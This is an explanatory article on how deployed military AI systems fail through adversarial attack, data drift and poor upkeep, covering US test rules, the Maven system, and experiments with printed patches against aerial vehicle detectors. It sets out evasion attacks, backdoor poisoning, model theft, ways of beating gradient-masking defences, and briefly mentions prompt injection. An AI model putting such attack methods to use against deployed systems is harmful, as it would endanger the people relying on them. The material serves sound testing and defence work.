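# Adversarial robustness, data drift and maintainability of deployed military AI systems

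## Terms, systems and the usual course of testing

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets in imagery, sort intelligence, summarise documents and steer drones. Most of these systems use machine learning, which derives a model's rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. A model is a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers. A model that did well in testing can still fail in service because an enemy deceives or corrupts it, conditions move away from the training examples, or nobody keeps it current. Engineers call these the problems of adversarial robustness, data drift and maintainability. Most of the public evidence about them in military systems comes from the United States.

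A hypothetical case helps distinguish these terms. An army buys software that finds vehicles in drone video. The developer trained it on footage from a desert exercise in July. In January the army uses it on a snowy front, where the enemy has painted its trucks white and hung nets over its tanks, and the software misses most of these vehicles.

### Attack, drift and poor upkeep

Data drift is a change, after training, in the data a system receives. For example, a tank detector trained on images of brown ground may later receive winter images in which the ground is white with snow, the shadows are longer, and the edges it learned to associate with a tank are less sharp. These changes occur without anyone trying to fool the detector.

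Concept drift occurs when the correct answer for the same input changes. Suppose the developer correctly labelled a type of farm truck "civilian", but the enemy has since begun to haul shells in such trucks. The trucks look the same in images as before, so checking for unusual images will not reveal that the label is now wrong.

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps working when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs, training data or software, as the enemy did with the paint and the nets. An evasion attack changes an input or a physical object so that a trained model misreads it. A net over a tank is an evasion attack, even though nets also hide tanks from people. Data poisoning is planting data in a training set so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, if a hostile supplier had added a few hundred tanks with a small painted mark to the desert footage and labelled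 them "rock", the finished model might ignore any tank with that mark.

The snow and the nets look alike in the drone's data because the detector finds fewer vehicles in both cases. They need different remedies because an enemy who sees his nets stop working will try something else, while snow does not change when the developer adds winter footage to the training set.

Maintainability is how quickly, cheaply and safely the people responsible for a deployed system can monitor, correct, retrain and retest it. Suppose the drone crews notice the misses in the first week, but the footage sits on memory cards, the contract does not cover new labelling, and the corrected model arrives in April, when the snow has turned to mud. Drift caused the first misses, but the later ones happened because the system was hard to maintain.

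All of this differs from ordinary accuracy on a test set, which is the share of answers a model gets right on examples the developer kept out of training. That score is an average, so it depends on the mix of examples. The effect is easiest to see in recall, the share of real vehicles that the model finds. Suppose the detector finds 95 of every 100 vehicles on bare ground and 60 of every 100 on snow. If 2 per cent of the vehicles in the test set are on snow, its recall is 94.3 per cent. At a front where 90 per cent are on snow, its recall is 63.5 per cent.

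An enemy is a worse problem than weather because he chooses how often the detector faces each condition. If the detector finds only 10 in 100 vehicles under one kind of net, he will put that net over every tank he has, however rare it was in the test set. Adversarial robustness therefore concerns the worst case that somebody can find and has the resources to create. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, warns that models tend to perform poorly in the worst case unless developers train them for robustness. It defines robustness more broadly than we do here, to cover any input or mission context, hostile or not.

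Test scores do not measure maintainability. Two armies could own identical detectors with identical test results, yet one could take a week to correct its copy and the other a year.

Even a well-chosen test set measures only the model. A detector may label every frame correctly but too late for the crew to act. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out in its recommendations on testing that technical measures may not track operational performance directly.

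### Four kinds of system

The detector in the example is a type of target recognition software, which finds and classifies objects such as vehicles in sensor data. It takes in images, video, radar or sonar returns and outputs a location, a label and usually a confidence score. Several of the ten projects that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, examined in 2026 involve target recognition. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, in *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), they include sensors meant to spot and track enemy drones in real time for the Army's planned XM30 infantry fighting vehicle, and target recognition for the Navy's uncrewed vessels.

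Decision support, one step further from the sensor, gathers the output of many sources and helps a staff choose what to do. The best-known example is Maven, a US programme begun in 2017 that applies AI to surveillance data and targeting. Maven started as target recognition. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it detects, identifies and characterises objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Its main software, the Maven Smart System, now does more than recognise targets. It takes in intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In it,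 a user works in a single program to turn an object into a detection by clicking on it, move the detection into a workflow, compare proposed courses of action and the weapons suited to each, and send the chosen action on.

Two programmes share the Maven name, which causes confusion. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, has run NGA Maven as a programme of record (a programme with its own formal standing and budget line) since November 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record*. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to give the other programme, the Maven Smart System, the same status by the end of September. A senior Pentagon official put the system's users at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven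 Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Accounts differ on whose software it is. Terrill describes it as government-owned and developed by the data company Palantir, whereas Stanley called it Palantir's product, which the department deploys as a service. This matters for upkeep because ownership affects who may open the software and change it.

Language models on military networks take in a typed request together with documents, messages or database records, and produce text, computer code or, when they act as agents, commands to other software. The Pentagon's portal for them, GenAI.mil, offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. GAO's ten projects include more specialised versions. US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are building agents for cyber operations, and the Marine Corps is trying out a network of agents for battalions and smaller units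 that have lost contact with headquarters. Attackers can exploit any document these models read. In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in the material it reads.

The categories overlap in practice. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. An error in a target-recognition model can thus carry through a decision-support display into a language model's summary, where the reader no longer sees the original image.

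Autonomous navigation and terminal guidance systems use camera images, motion sensors and, where jamming allows, satellite positioning to produce steering commands. Terminal guidance covers the last stretch of a flight, when a drone or missile holds its course to a target, often after the operator has lost the radio link. A related project, Special Operations Command's CHAOS, is meant to let air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together autonomously. A person usually has a chance to check the output of the other three families of systems before anything happens, but not in a drone's final seconds, so an error in reading the scene immediately causes a steering error.

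### From data collection to retraining

The developer, usually a contractor, first specifies the model's inputs and outputs, then collects and labels examples, trains the model and assesses it. In the invented case, the developer had desert footage from July and used it at this stage.

The rules for operational testing are meant to catch such gaps by keeping some data from the developer. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), developers use one dataset to train the model and another to tune it, and they share a third with the testers for final checks. The testers hold back a fourth, the independent test dataset, which shares no examples with the others and must include conditions outside the training data. A few hours of winter footage in that fourth set would have revealed the detector's weakness before deployment, but the testers would have had to think of including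 it. The Department of Defense guidebook cautions that test data too similar to the training data reveals little about performance in unfamiliar conditions, while data too different makes the model fail without teaching the testers much.

Developmental testing runs alongside this work to find faults and check that the product meets its specifications. Contractors and government test teams carry it out, and the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the test strategies of major programmes.

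Operational testing checks whether typical users can accomplish their mission with the system under realistic conditions. For the detector, that would mean ordinary drone crews, moving vehicles, poor light and an opposing force free to use its own nets. Each service has an operational test agency that plans and runs these trials. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) independently oversees the tests of programmes on its list. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the office as the defence secretary's senior adviser on operational testing. The manual also requires testing against evasion, data poisoning and attempts to extract information from a model. It does not yet apply to generative AI, including the language models described above.

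Separating the builder from the tester protects the result from the builder's optimism, but it also makes testing harder. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), published in a journal for test professionals, argues that many test methods from machine-learning research are inadequate for American defence programmes because developers and government testers work in separate organisations. The manual addresses this problem by making the programme manager, the official who runs the purchase, responsible for getting testers access to training data and technical specifications.

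The software also needs a formal security approval, called an authorization to operate, before it may run on a government network. An authorizing official weighs the security risk and accepts or refuses it. The process can take up to 18 months, according to Stanley, whose department is looking for ways to shorten it. The approval concerns the security of the software and its network, so a detector that cannot detect tanks in snow could still receive it.

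Systems need monitoring after they are deployed. Under the Department of Defense manual, the programme manager should provide a maintenance plan that names the events that will trigger a new test, and the test organisations should enable timely detection of data drift and support a return to an earlier version if performance drops. However, three of the ten project officials whom GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

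*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force by the National Academies, the country's scientific advisory body, describes what retraining a deployed model requires. The aircraft or drone must record its sensor data in a usable form and send it back, staff must add the new observations to the training set, and testers must try the new model on the old conditions as well as the new ones. This last step is meant to catch regressions, which are cases the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. For example, a detector retrained on snow may have become worse in the desert.

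Two practical obstacles are particular to the military. Commercial tools for this cycle are mostly designed for a constant, fast connection, which units at the front often lack, so some retraining and retesting will probably have to happen in the field, according to the study. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, also said that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres.

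In the United States, the developer builds the system, the service's test agency tests it, and the operational test office checks that testing. For Maven, Feinberg's memo moves administration to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and security approval to Research and Engineering, as DefenseScoop reports. The digital and AI office itself now belongs to Research and Engineering, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). One undersecretary would therefore be responsible for running the programme, approving its security and overseeing developmental tests. That arrangement may save time, but it also makes the operational test office the main check from outside the undersecretary's chain of command.

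The United Kingdom has traditionally divided the work by organisation more than by type of test. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory researches and evaluates new technology for the Ministry of Defence, Defence Equipment and Support buys equipment and manages the contractors, and the front-line commands try out the equipment with their own users and take it into service. The Defence Safety Authority regulates safety separately. Britain has no close counterpart to the American operational test office.

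### Why one test before fielding is not enough

The American testing sequence developed around aircraft. In the Air Force's traditional process, as a National Academies study describes it, an aircraft that fails developmental tests goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational tests goes back to developmental testing. An aircraft that passes both goes to the units. Some years later the Air Force declares full operational capability, which marks the end of development and testing. The study credits this process with about 70 years of good results for most weapon systems but concludes that it fails for AI.

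Trial results for an aircraft keep most of their value because its wing and engine will still be there next year. A trial of a model measures one version under one set of conditions, and the result may no longer apply once the version is replaced or the season changes. The Department of Defense guidebook calls the resulting gap between fielded and tested performance "performance drift" and lists frequent software updates and changes in the environment among its causes. Even retraining on identical data can produce a different model, because training involves chance.

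The difference between models and conventional equipment is one of degree. Engines wear out, enemies learn to jam radars, and modern aircraft also receive new software. Testing a model before fielding it is still useful, since a winter trial would have kept the hypothetical detector out of service. But a model needs retesting far more often, and the reason may have nothing to do with the battlefield. By September 2026 the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's model with OpenAI's in Maven after a dispute with Anthropic, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei and AI in the hands of the military* (2026), the only source here for the change. After such a change, the language model's answers would have to be tested again, though most test results for Maven's maps, networks and user training would still apply.

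This has a cost that older budgets did not include. When an ordinary weapon enters service, the programme can shrink its test team and close some of its facilities. According to the guidebook, a programme for a machine learning system has to keep paying for both.

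## What theory says about attack, drift and the limits of a test

The formal definition of adversarial robustness keeps the average of an ordinary test score but puts a worst case inside it. Take an input x, such as the pixel values of a drone image, with its correct label y. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about that image, and ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an attacker add a change δ to each input first. The quantity to make small is then

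average over all (x, y) of [ the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) for any δ in S ]

where S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Suppose a detector labels 95 of 100 images correctly, but for 60 of those 95 some change in S would make it wrong. Its ordinary accuracy is 95 per cent and its worst-case accuracy is 35 per cent.

The second figure means little unless the reader knows S, the set of allowed changes. Most laboratory work lets every pixel change by up to some small amount, to approximate changes too faint for a person to notice. A camouflage net falls outside that set because it changes a few hundred pixels a great deal and the rest not at all. A model could therefore be perfectly robust to faint changes and still miss a tank under a net. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, argues that any claim of robustness should specify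 which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. These are L and S in the formula, and a contract that only demands a "robust" detector specifies neither.

Taking the largest loss also assumes an attacker who can find the worst change, which in practice usually means one who knows the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, calls this a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and any defence in place. Few real attackers know that much, but testers use the assumption to measure the worst case. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who cannot query the target at all may train a substitute model, find changes that fool it and try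 them on the target, because different models often fail on the same altered images. Keeping the model secret therefore gives a military developer some protection, at least until the enemy recovers a drone with the model on board.

### How small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input, such as a pixel's brightness, by a weight, adds the results into a score and decides by whether the score is above zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why such a model can be fragile. An attacker who knows the weights can lower the score by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one, all by the same small amount. The effects add up, so the score falls by the change per pixel times the average absolute weight times the number of pixels.

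An image of 100 by 100 pixels gives a linear classifier 10,000 inputs, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and the score is 1.5 in favour of "tank". An attacker changes each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image, in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2, from 1.5 to −0.5, and the classifier no longer labels the image "tank".

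Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the changes it causes mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, the typical shift from noise is 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the shift the attacker causes. A detector can therefore pass a test with noisy images and still be highly vulnerable to an attack whose changes are fainter than the noise.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a small change to the input is enough to alter a linear model's decision only when the score is small compared with the overall size of the weights, so some linear models are not vulnerable to small changes. It also compares the model's decision with the correct one, because if a change really turns a picture of a tank into a picture of a truck, "truck" is the correct answer.

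Deep networks, which pass the input through many layers, are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their method computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and then changes every pixel's brightness by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. One network misclassified about 1 per cent of ordinary handwritten digits and 89.4 per cent of the altered ones. The changes were large, up to a quarter of the brightness range, though people could still read the digits.

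The attack carried over to deep networks better than the linear explanation for it did. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposed an alternative but still described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks respond along the direction of the attack and found them less linear there than in random directions, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists several rival explanations, including that networks rely on patterns that help predict the label but mean nothing to people. The multiplication above is therefore a reliable guide only for linear models.

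Testers who take a single step along the gradient may miss the worst change, because the gradient changes along the way. Mądry and colleagues took many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and pulling the image back whenever it left S. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and always ended at a similar loss. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better, though they could not exclude rare exceptions. Their evidence comes from small pictures of digits and everyday objects.

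### What access each attack needs

Altering an input is only one way to attack a model. The table follows the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, who call model theft "model extraction".

| Attack | What the attacker must control | When it happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input, or the scene in front of the sensor | In service | A wrong answer on that input |
| Data poisoning to degrade the model | Part of the training data, often a large part | Training or retraining | Worse answers in general |
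| Data poisoning to plant a backdoor | Part of the training data and, later, the input | Training, then service | Normal answers until a chosen trigger appears |
| Model theft | The ability to submit many inputs and read the answers, or to take physical measurements of the hardware | In service | An approximate copy, useful for preparing evasion attacks |

Evasion needs the least access, because an enemy can paint his own tanks as he likes. It may not require mathematics either. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 evasion attempts, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing gradients. Prompt injection also needs little access, since the attacker only has to get a language model to process his document.

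Poisoning that degrades a model generally shows up in its ordinary test scores, but a backdoor does not, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. The painted mark that made tanks pass for rocks in the hypothetical desert footage is one such trigger. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' study for the Air Force, calls it intractable to test every possible trigger. Even a patch of five by five pixels, each black or white, can take about 33.5 million forms, not counting its position in the image. The chapter therefore gives higher priority to keeping attackers away from the data and monitoring the model in service.

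Real cases of poisoning are rare because attackers find it hard to get at training data. In the cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, including attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, the attackers exploited a model that kept learning from new data. Retraining on recent battlefield footage is the usual remedy for drift, but it exposes armies to the same risk, because the enemy appears in that footage and can stage scenes to mislead the model. Operators of industrial plants also retrain attack detectors on fresh sensor data to keep up with changes in the plant, and an intruder who imitates a faulty sensor during retraining can teach the detector to accept a later attack.

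Attackers usually steal a model as a step toward another goal, because a good enough copy lets an attacker with only black-box access use white-box methods. Query limits slow this down but do not stop a determined attacker with ample resources.

Concern about these attacks should not displace concern about more familiar ones. The National Academies consider that conventional intrusions into the surrounding software and networks may be an even larger risk than the newer attacks on models. Such an intrusion may also give an enemy the access that poisoning and white-box evasion require.

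### Training against attacks, and proofs of robustness

Adversarial training applies the worst-case formula. The developer attacks the current model, trains it on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats the cycle with the adjusted model. Using their one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise instead left it at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the noise, as the linear arithmetic would suggest. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent, so its confidence scores would have given an operator little warning.

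The best networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 89 per cent accuracy on digits under the stronger multi-step attack, but only 46 per cent on small colour photographs. They also had to be much larger than networks for unaltered images. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so a detector hardened against nets may miss more tanks that have no nets. Whether the training helps overall depends on how often the enemy uses nets.

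Mądry and colleagues say that a small worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed attack will succeed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in guarantees, says that adversarial training cannot provide that guarantee. These claims are compatible because the guarantee depends on the true maximum loss for every image, and a developer using adversarial training knows only the largest loss that their own attack found.

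For the same reason, testers have to attack a defence with full knowledge of how it works. A defence might, for example, round every pixel to a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. The defence looks perfect, but many altered images would still fool the model. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find those images by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have beaten several published defences this way. They also report that Tramèr and colleagues got round 13 defences by designing attacks for them, and that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs.

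MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a federally funded research centre, advised Pentagon evaluators to plot a model's performance against the size of the change, both for random changes and for the most harmful ones. It describes the curve for harmful changes as a lower bound on robustness. That is correct only if the search found the worst changes, because otherwise a stronger attack could reduce performance further.

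Certified robustness supplies a true lower bound, because a certificate proves that no change within a stated set can alter the model's answer. For the linear model above, the proof is short. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If all 10,000 weights have size 0.01, the score can move by at most 1 for each unit of length, so no change shorter than 1.5 can alter the answer when the score is 1.5. Lipschitz-bounded networks apply this idea to deep models through a design that limits how fast the output can change. Formal verification instead turns the network and the allowed changes into a system of constraints, and a solver searches for a counterexample. For common networks this problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in all cases as the network grows. *Lipschitz Thinking* rules out complete verification in real time for networks of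 an interesting size.

Randomised smoothing copes with larger networks. The software adds random noise to an image many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most frequent answer. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the length of change that cannot overturn the answer as

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)]

where σ is the strength of the noise, a is a cautious low estimate of the winning answer's share, b is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, r is about 0.32. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, that allows a change of 0.0032 in each, less than one grey level. A net that changes 400 pixels by half the brightness range makes a change of length 10, about thirty times what the certificate covers.

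A certificate also applies to one image at a time, so nobody can certify images the system has not yet received. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the certificate as a guarantee that the prediction stays constant within the stated set of changes around that input. The prediction can still be wrong. If the detector has mistaken a tank for a rock, a certificate may confirm that small changes to the image will not correct the mistake.

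Smoothing also has drawbacks. *LipNeXt* (2026), which promotes a rival method, notes that smoothing can certify an input wrongly because it relies on sampling, though usually in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. Smoothing also needs thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image. At 30 frames a second and 10,000 runs a frame, a drone would have to run its model 300,000 times a second.

Certificates are more practical before deployment, on recorded images, where testers can combine them with attacks. Suppose that a detector fails on 40 of 100 test images because of attacks or ordinary errors, and that certificates cover 25 images it labels correctly. Its worst-case accuracy on that set, for the changes in S, is then between 25 and 60 per cent, because the testers do not know whether any of those changes would make it fail on the other 35 images.

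### Drift in symbols

In the worst-case formula, S is the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. Drift affects the average instead, because the images a system receives in service no longer come from the population that the developer sampled. Drift may change any of three probabilities. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is how common each label is, and P(y|x) is the probability that label y is correct for a given input x.

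Snow changes P(x) because white backgrounds become common, but P(y|x) stays the same because a clear image of a tank on snow shows a tank in any season. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It would not harm a model that had learned P(y|x) perfectly, but real models learn P(y|x) well only where they had enough examples. The change can also be slow and mundane. The National Academies mention dirt on sensors, gradual changes in the landscape and updates to sensor software, and they warn that models cannot reliably recognise data unlike their training data. Better engineering may not remove this weakness entirely. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that reliable detection is impossible when unfamiliar inputs overlap with familiar ones.

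Concept drift changes P(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, but may leave P(x), the distribution of images, unchanged. This can happen when farm trucks begin to carry shells. Drift detectors that compare incoming images with the training set measure only changes in P(x), so they can miss this kind of drift, and somebody has to find out what the trucks carry.

A change in P(y), or label shift, means that targets become more or less common while each target looks the same as before. It may leave the detector's own error rates untouched and still ruin its usefulness. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 90 per cent of targets, its sensitivity, and for 5 per cent of other objects. It examines 10,000 objects:

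| | 20% are targets | 1% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 1,800 | 90 |
| Other objects | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 15% |

A crew that learned to trust the detector during an armoured assault would be wrong to trust it a month later, when the tanks have left and the road is full of civilian traffic, even though the software has not changed. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. The detector is about 95 per cent accurate where targets are rare, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99 per cent accurate there.

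The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.2 per cent to bring the share of correct alarms back to 82 per cent. An easier option is to require a second sensor to agree. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, about 77 per cent of alarms would be correct, but the pair would detect only 81 of every 100 targets. The real gain would be smaller, because two cameras pointed at the same bus-shaped shadow are unlikely to make independent errors.

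A change in P(y) also alters P(y|x) for ambiguous images, because a blurred shape is more likely to be a tank where tanks are common. Unlike with concept drift, a developer who knows the new share of targets can correct for this change by recalculating the probabilities, without relabelling anything.

### What a run of successes proves

Testers often want to show that a system rarely fails. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and it is lower still for any higher failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

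After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Thirty clean flights therefore exclude only failure rates above about 10 per cent, and lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean flights. A single failure among the 300 trials raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The limit applies to the mixture of conditions in the test. If 2 per cent of the 300 trials took place on snow, as in the hypothetical test set for the vehicle detector, that is six trials. Six trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate on snow of up to 39 per cent, and another 3,000 desert trials would not lower that figure. MIT Lincoln Laboratory points out that a larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but only a more varied and representative one reduces bias.

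The trials must also be independent. Three hundred consecutive frames from a drone camera cover about ten seconds and show the same few vehicles in the same light. They are worth closer to one trial than to 300, so counting each frame as a trial overstates the evidence.

### When the enemy chooses and the model changes

An intelligent enemy deliberately violates the assumption that situations are drawn independently. Suppose a detector fails in one in a thousand of the situations that testers might draw at random. A test of 300 random situations has a 74 per cent chance of missing the weakness. An enemy who finds it will recreate that situation every time, and the failure rate may approach 100 per cent. The test statistics are correct when situations arise by chance, but they do not apply when an enemy chooses them.

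An attacker also gains more from each weakness he finds than he would against human crews. Ten drones running the same model may all misread the same net, whereas ten drones that each failed independently 1 per cent of the time would almost never all fail together.

Testers can respond by searching for failures as an enemy would, but such a search does not produce a failure rate. If a capable team spends a month attacking a detector and finds nothing, it has shown that a successful attack would probably take a similar team more than a month of work. Vassilev and colleagues argue that adversarial testing can close off many routes of attack and make the rest too difficult for some attackers, even where theory rules out complete protection.

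Retraining also weakens the evidence, because the 300 trials tested only the old version. They make it plausible that the new version works, since it shares most of the old one's data and design, but they no longer support the 1 per cent limit.

The old test still limits the new model's failure rate, which cannot exceed the old model's rate plus the share of cases on which the two disagree. Testers can measure disagreement without labelling any images, by running both versions on the same recorded footage. If 600 independent images from the old test conditions produce no disagreement, the new failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence in the old test and this comparison together. This may save a lot of work after a small repair, but it helps less after a large update, because the developer retrained the model to change its answers.

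Frequent updates also give a system more opportunities to pass a test by chance. Suppose a contractor submits 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, and each faces 300 fresh trials. The chance that at least one version passes without a failure is about 63 per cent, so a pass is much weaker evidence than it appears if the programme keeps submitting versions until one succeeds. Reusing the same test data makes this worse, since the developer can tune the model to the answers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore advises evaluators who have shared their test data to use a completely new set for the next test.

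A programme that updates its model every week and wants 300 fresh trials for each update needs 15,600 a year, and a tight deployment deadline leaves time for fewer.

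## Experiments with attacks on sensors and target recognition

Many attacks in the research literature are digital, meaning they edit an image file. An enemy who wants to hide a truck from a drone can seldom do that, because the file exists only on the drone and the network behind it. He usually needs a physical attack, which puts something in the camera's view that still fools the detector after printing, weather and the lens have altered its appearance. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen et al., 2021) presented one of the first physical attacks on a detector for aerial images. *CBA* (2023) still described such work as somewhat scarce.

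### Printed patterns on cars

Du and colleagues trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, to find cars in overhead photographs. The detector gives each possible object an objectness score from 0 to 1 for its confidence that something is there. They counted a car as detected if its score reached 0.5. In a white-box attack, they used full knowledge of the detector to compute coloured patterns that lower the score. They computed each pattern from photographs of the test site, taken from the same height as the test images.

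The researchers then printed the patterns and filmed three cars, from a tenth-floor balcony about 40 metres above a side street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. One design was an A0-sized sheet on the car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres long, so a driver could park between them without altering the car. For comparison, they also digitally added learned and random patterns to photographs. The table shows the average fall in the objectness score.

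| Pattern and place | Random pattern, added by computer | Learned pattern, added by computer | Learned pattern, printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 29% | 71% | 66 to 80% |
| Ground, side street | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Roof, car park | 51% | 88% | 25 to 79% |

On the side street, the roof pattern worked as well outdoors as on the computer. The strips were more effective than the roof pattern on the computer but did worse outdoors, probably because a small placement error or a change of viewpoint alters how they line up with the car. In the car park, the score fell by 79 per cent for a blue car, 49 per cent for a grey one and 25 per cent for a white one.

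A 25 per cent fall in score may not hide a car from the detector. If the white car scored 0.9 without the pattern, it would still score about 0.67 with it, well above the threshold. A grey car that started at 0.9 would drop to about 0.46, below the threshold, and the detector would miss it.

Du and colleagues filmed almost 5,800 frames with patterns in place, but these show only three cars in two locations, so they amount to far fewer independent trials. The researchers also printed only learned patterns, so they could not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the roof with paper in this footage. In the car park simulation, a random pattern cut the score by 51 per cent, twice the drop caused by the printed learned pattern on the white car.

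Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran a new version of the computer experiment, again with YOLOv3 and an attacker who knew everything about the model. They credit their table of physical results to Du and colleagues, whose paper contains the same numbers, so the two papers report one field experiment between them.

Woo and Lee's digital results help separate the effect of the learned pattern from the effect of covering the roof. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for missed objects, false alarms and badly placed outlines. The detector scored 56.2 on unaltered images, 20.0 when the cars had random patterns on their roofs and 6.0 when they had learned ones. Random patterns therefore lowered the score by 36 points, compared with 50 for learned patterns. Woo and Lee attribute the drop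 mainly to the learned patterns, which fits their objectness scores but not this result for roofs.

The choice of measure also affects their conclusion about weather. They computed some patterns with simulated snow, rain and fog, and concluded that this made the attack weaker. The attack was weaker when measured by objectness scores, but these patterns did more damage to mean average precision in all six comparisons. A drone crew cares whether the vehicle appears on the screen, so an objectness score alone is a poor guide to how the attack would affect them.

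### A Jeep filmed from a drone

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, were more sceptical in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They wanted to know whether an enemy could use these attacks in a war. They put printed patterns on a Jeep and along its route, then drove it across high desert and through dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres).

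The researchers tried three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images, and again assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detectors. In digital tests, the patterns reduced detection almost to zero for all three. Outdoors, they had some effect at 100 feet, where the detectors identified the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them. Zhang and colleagues do not give a success rate for the outdoor flights.

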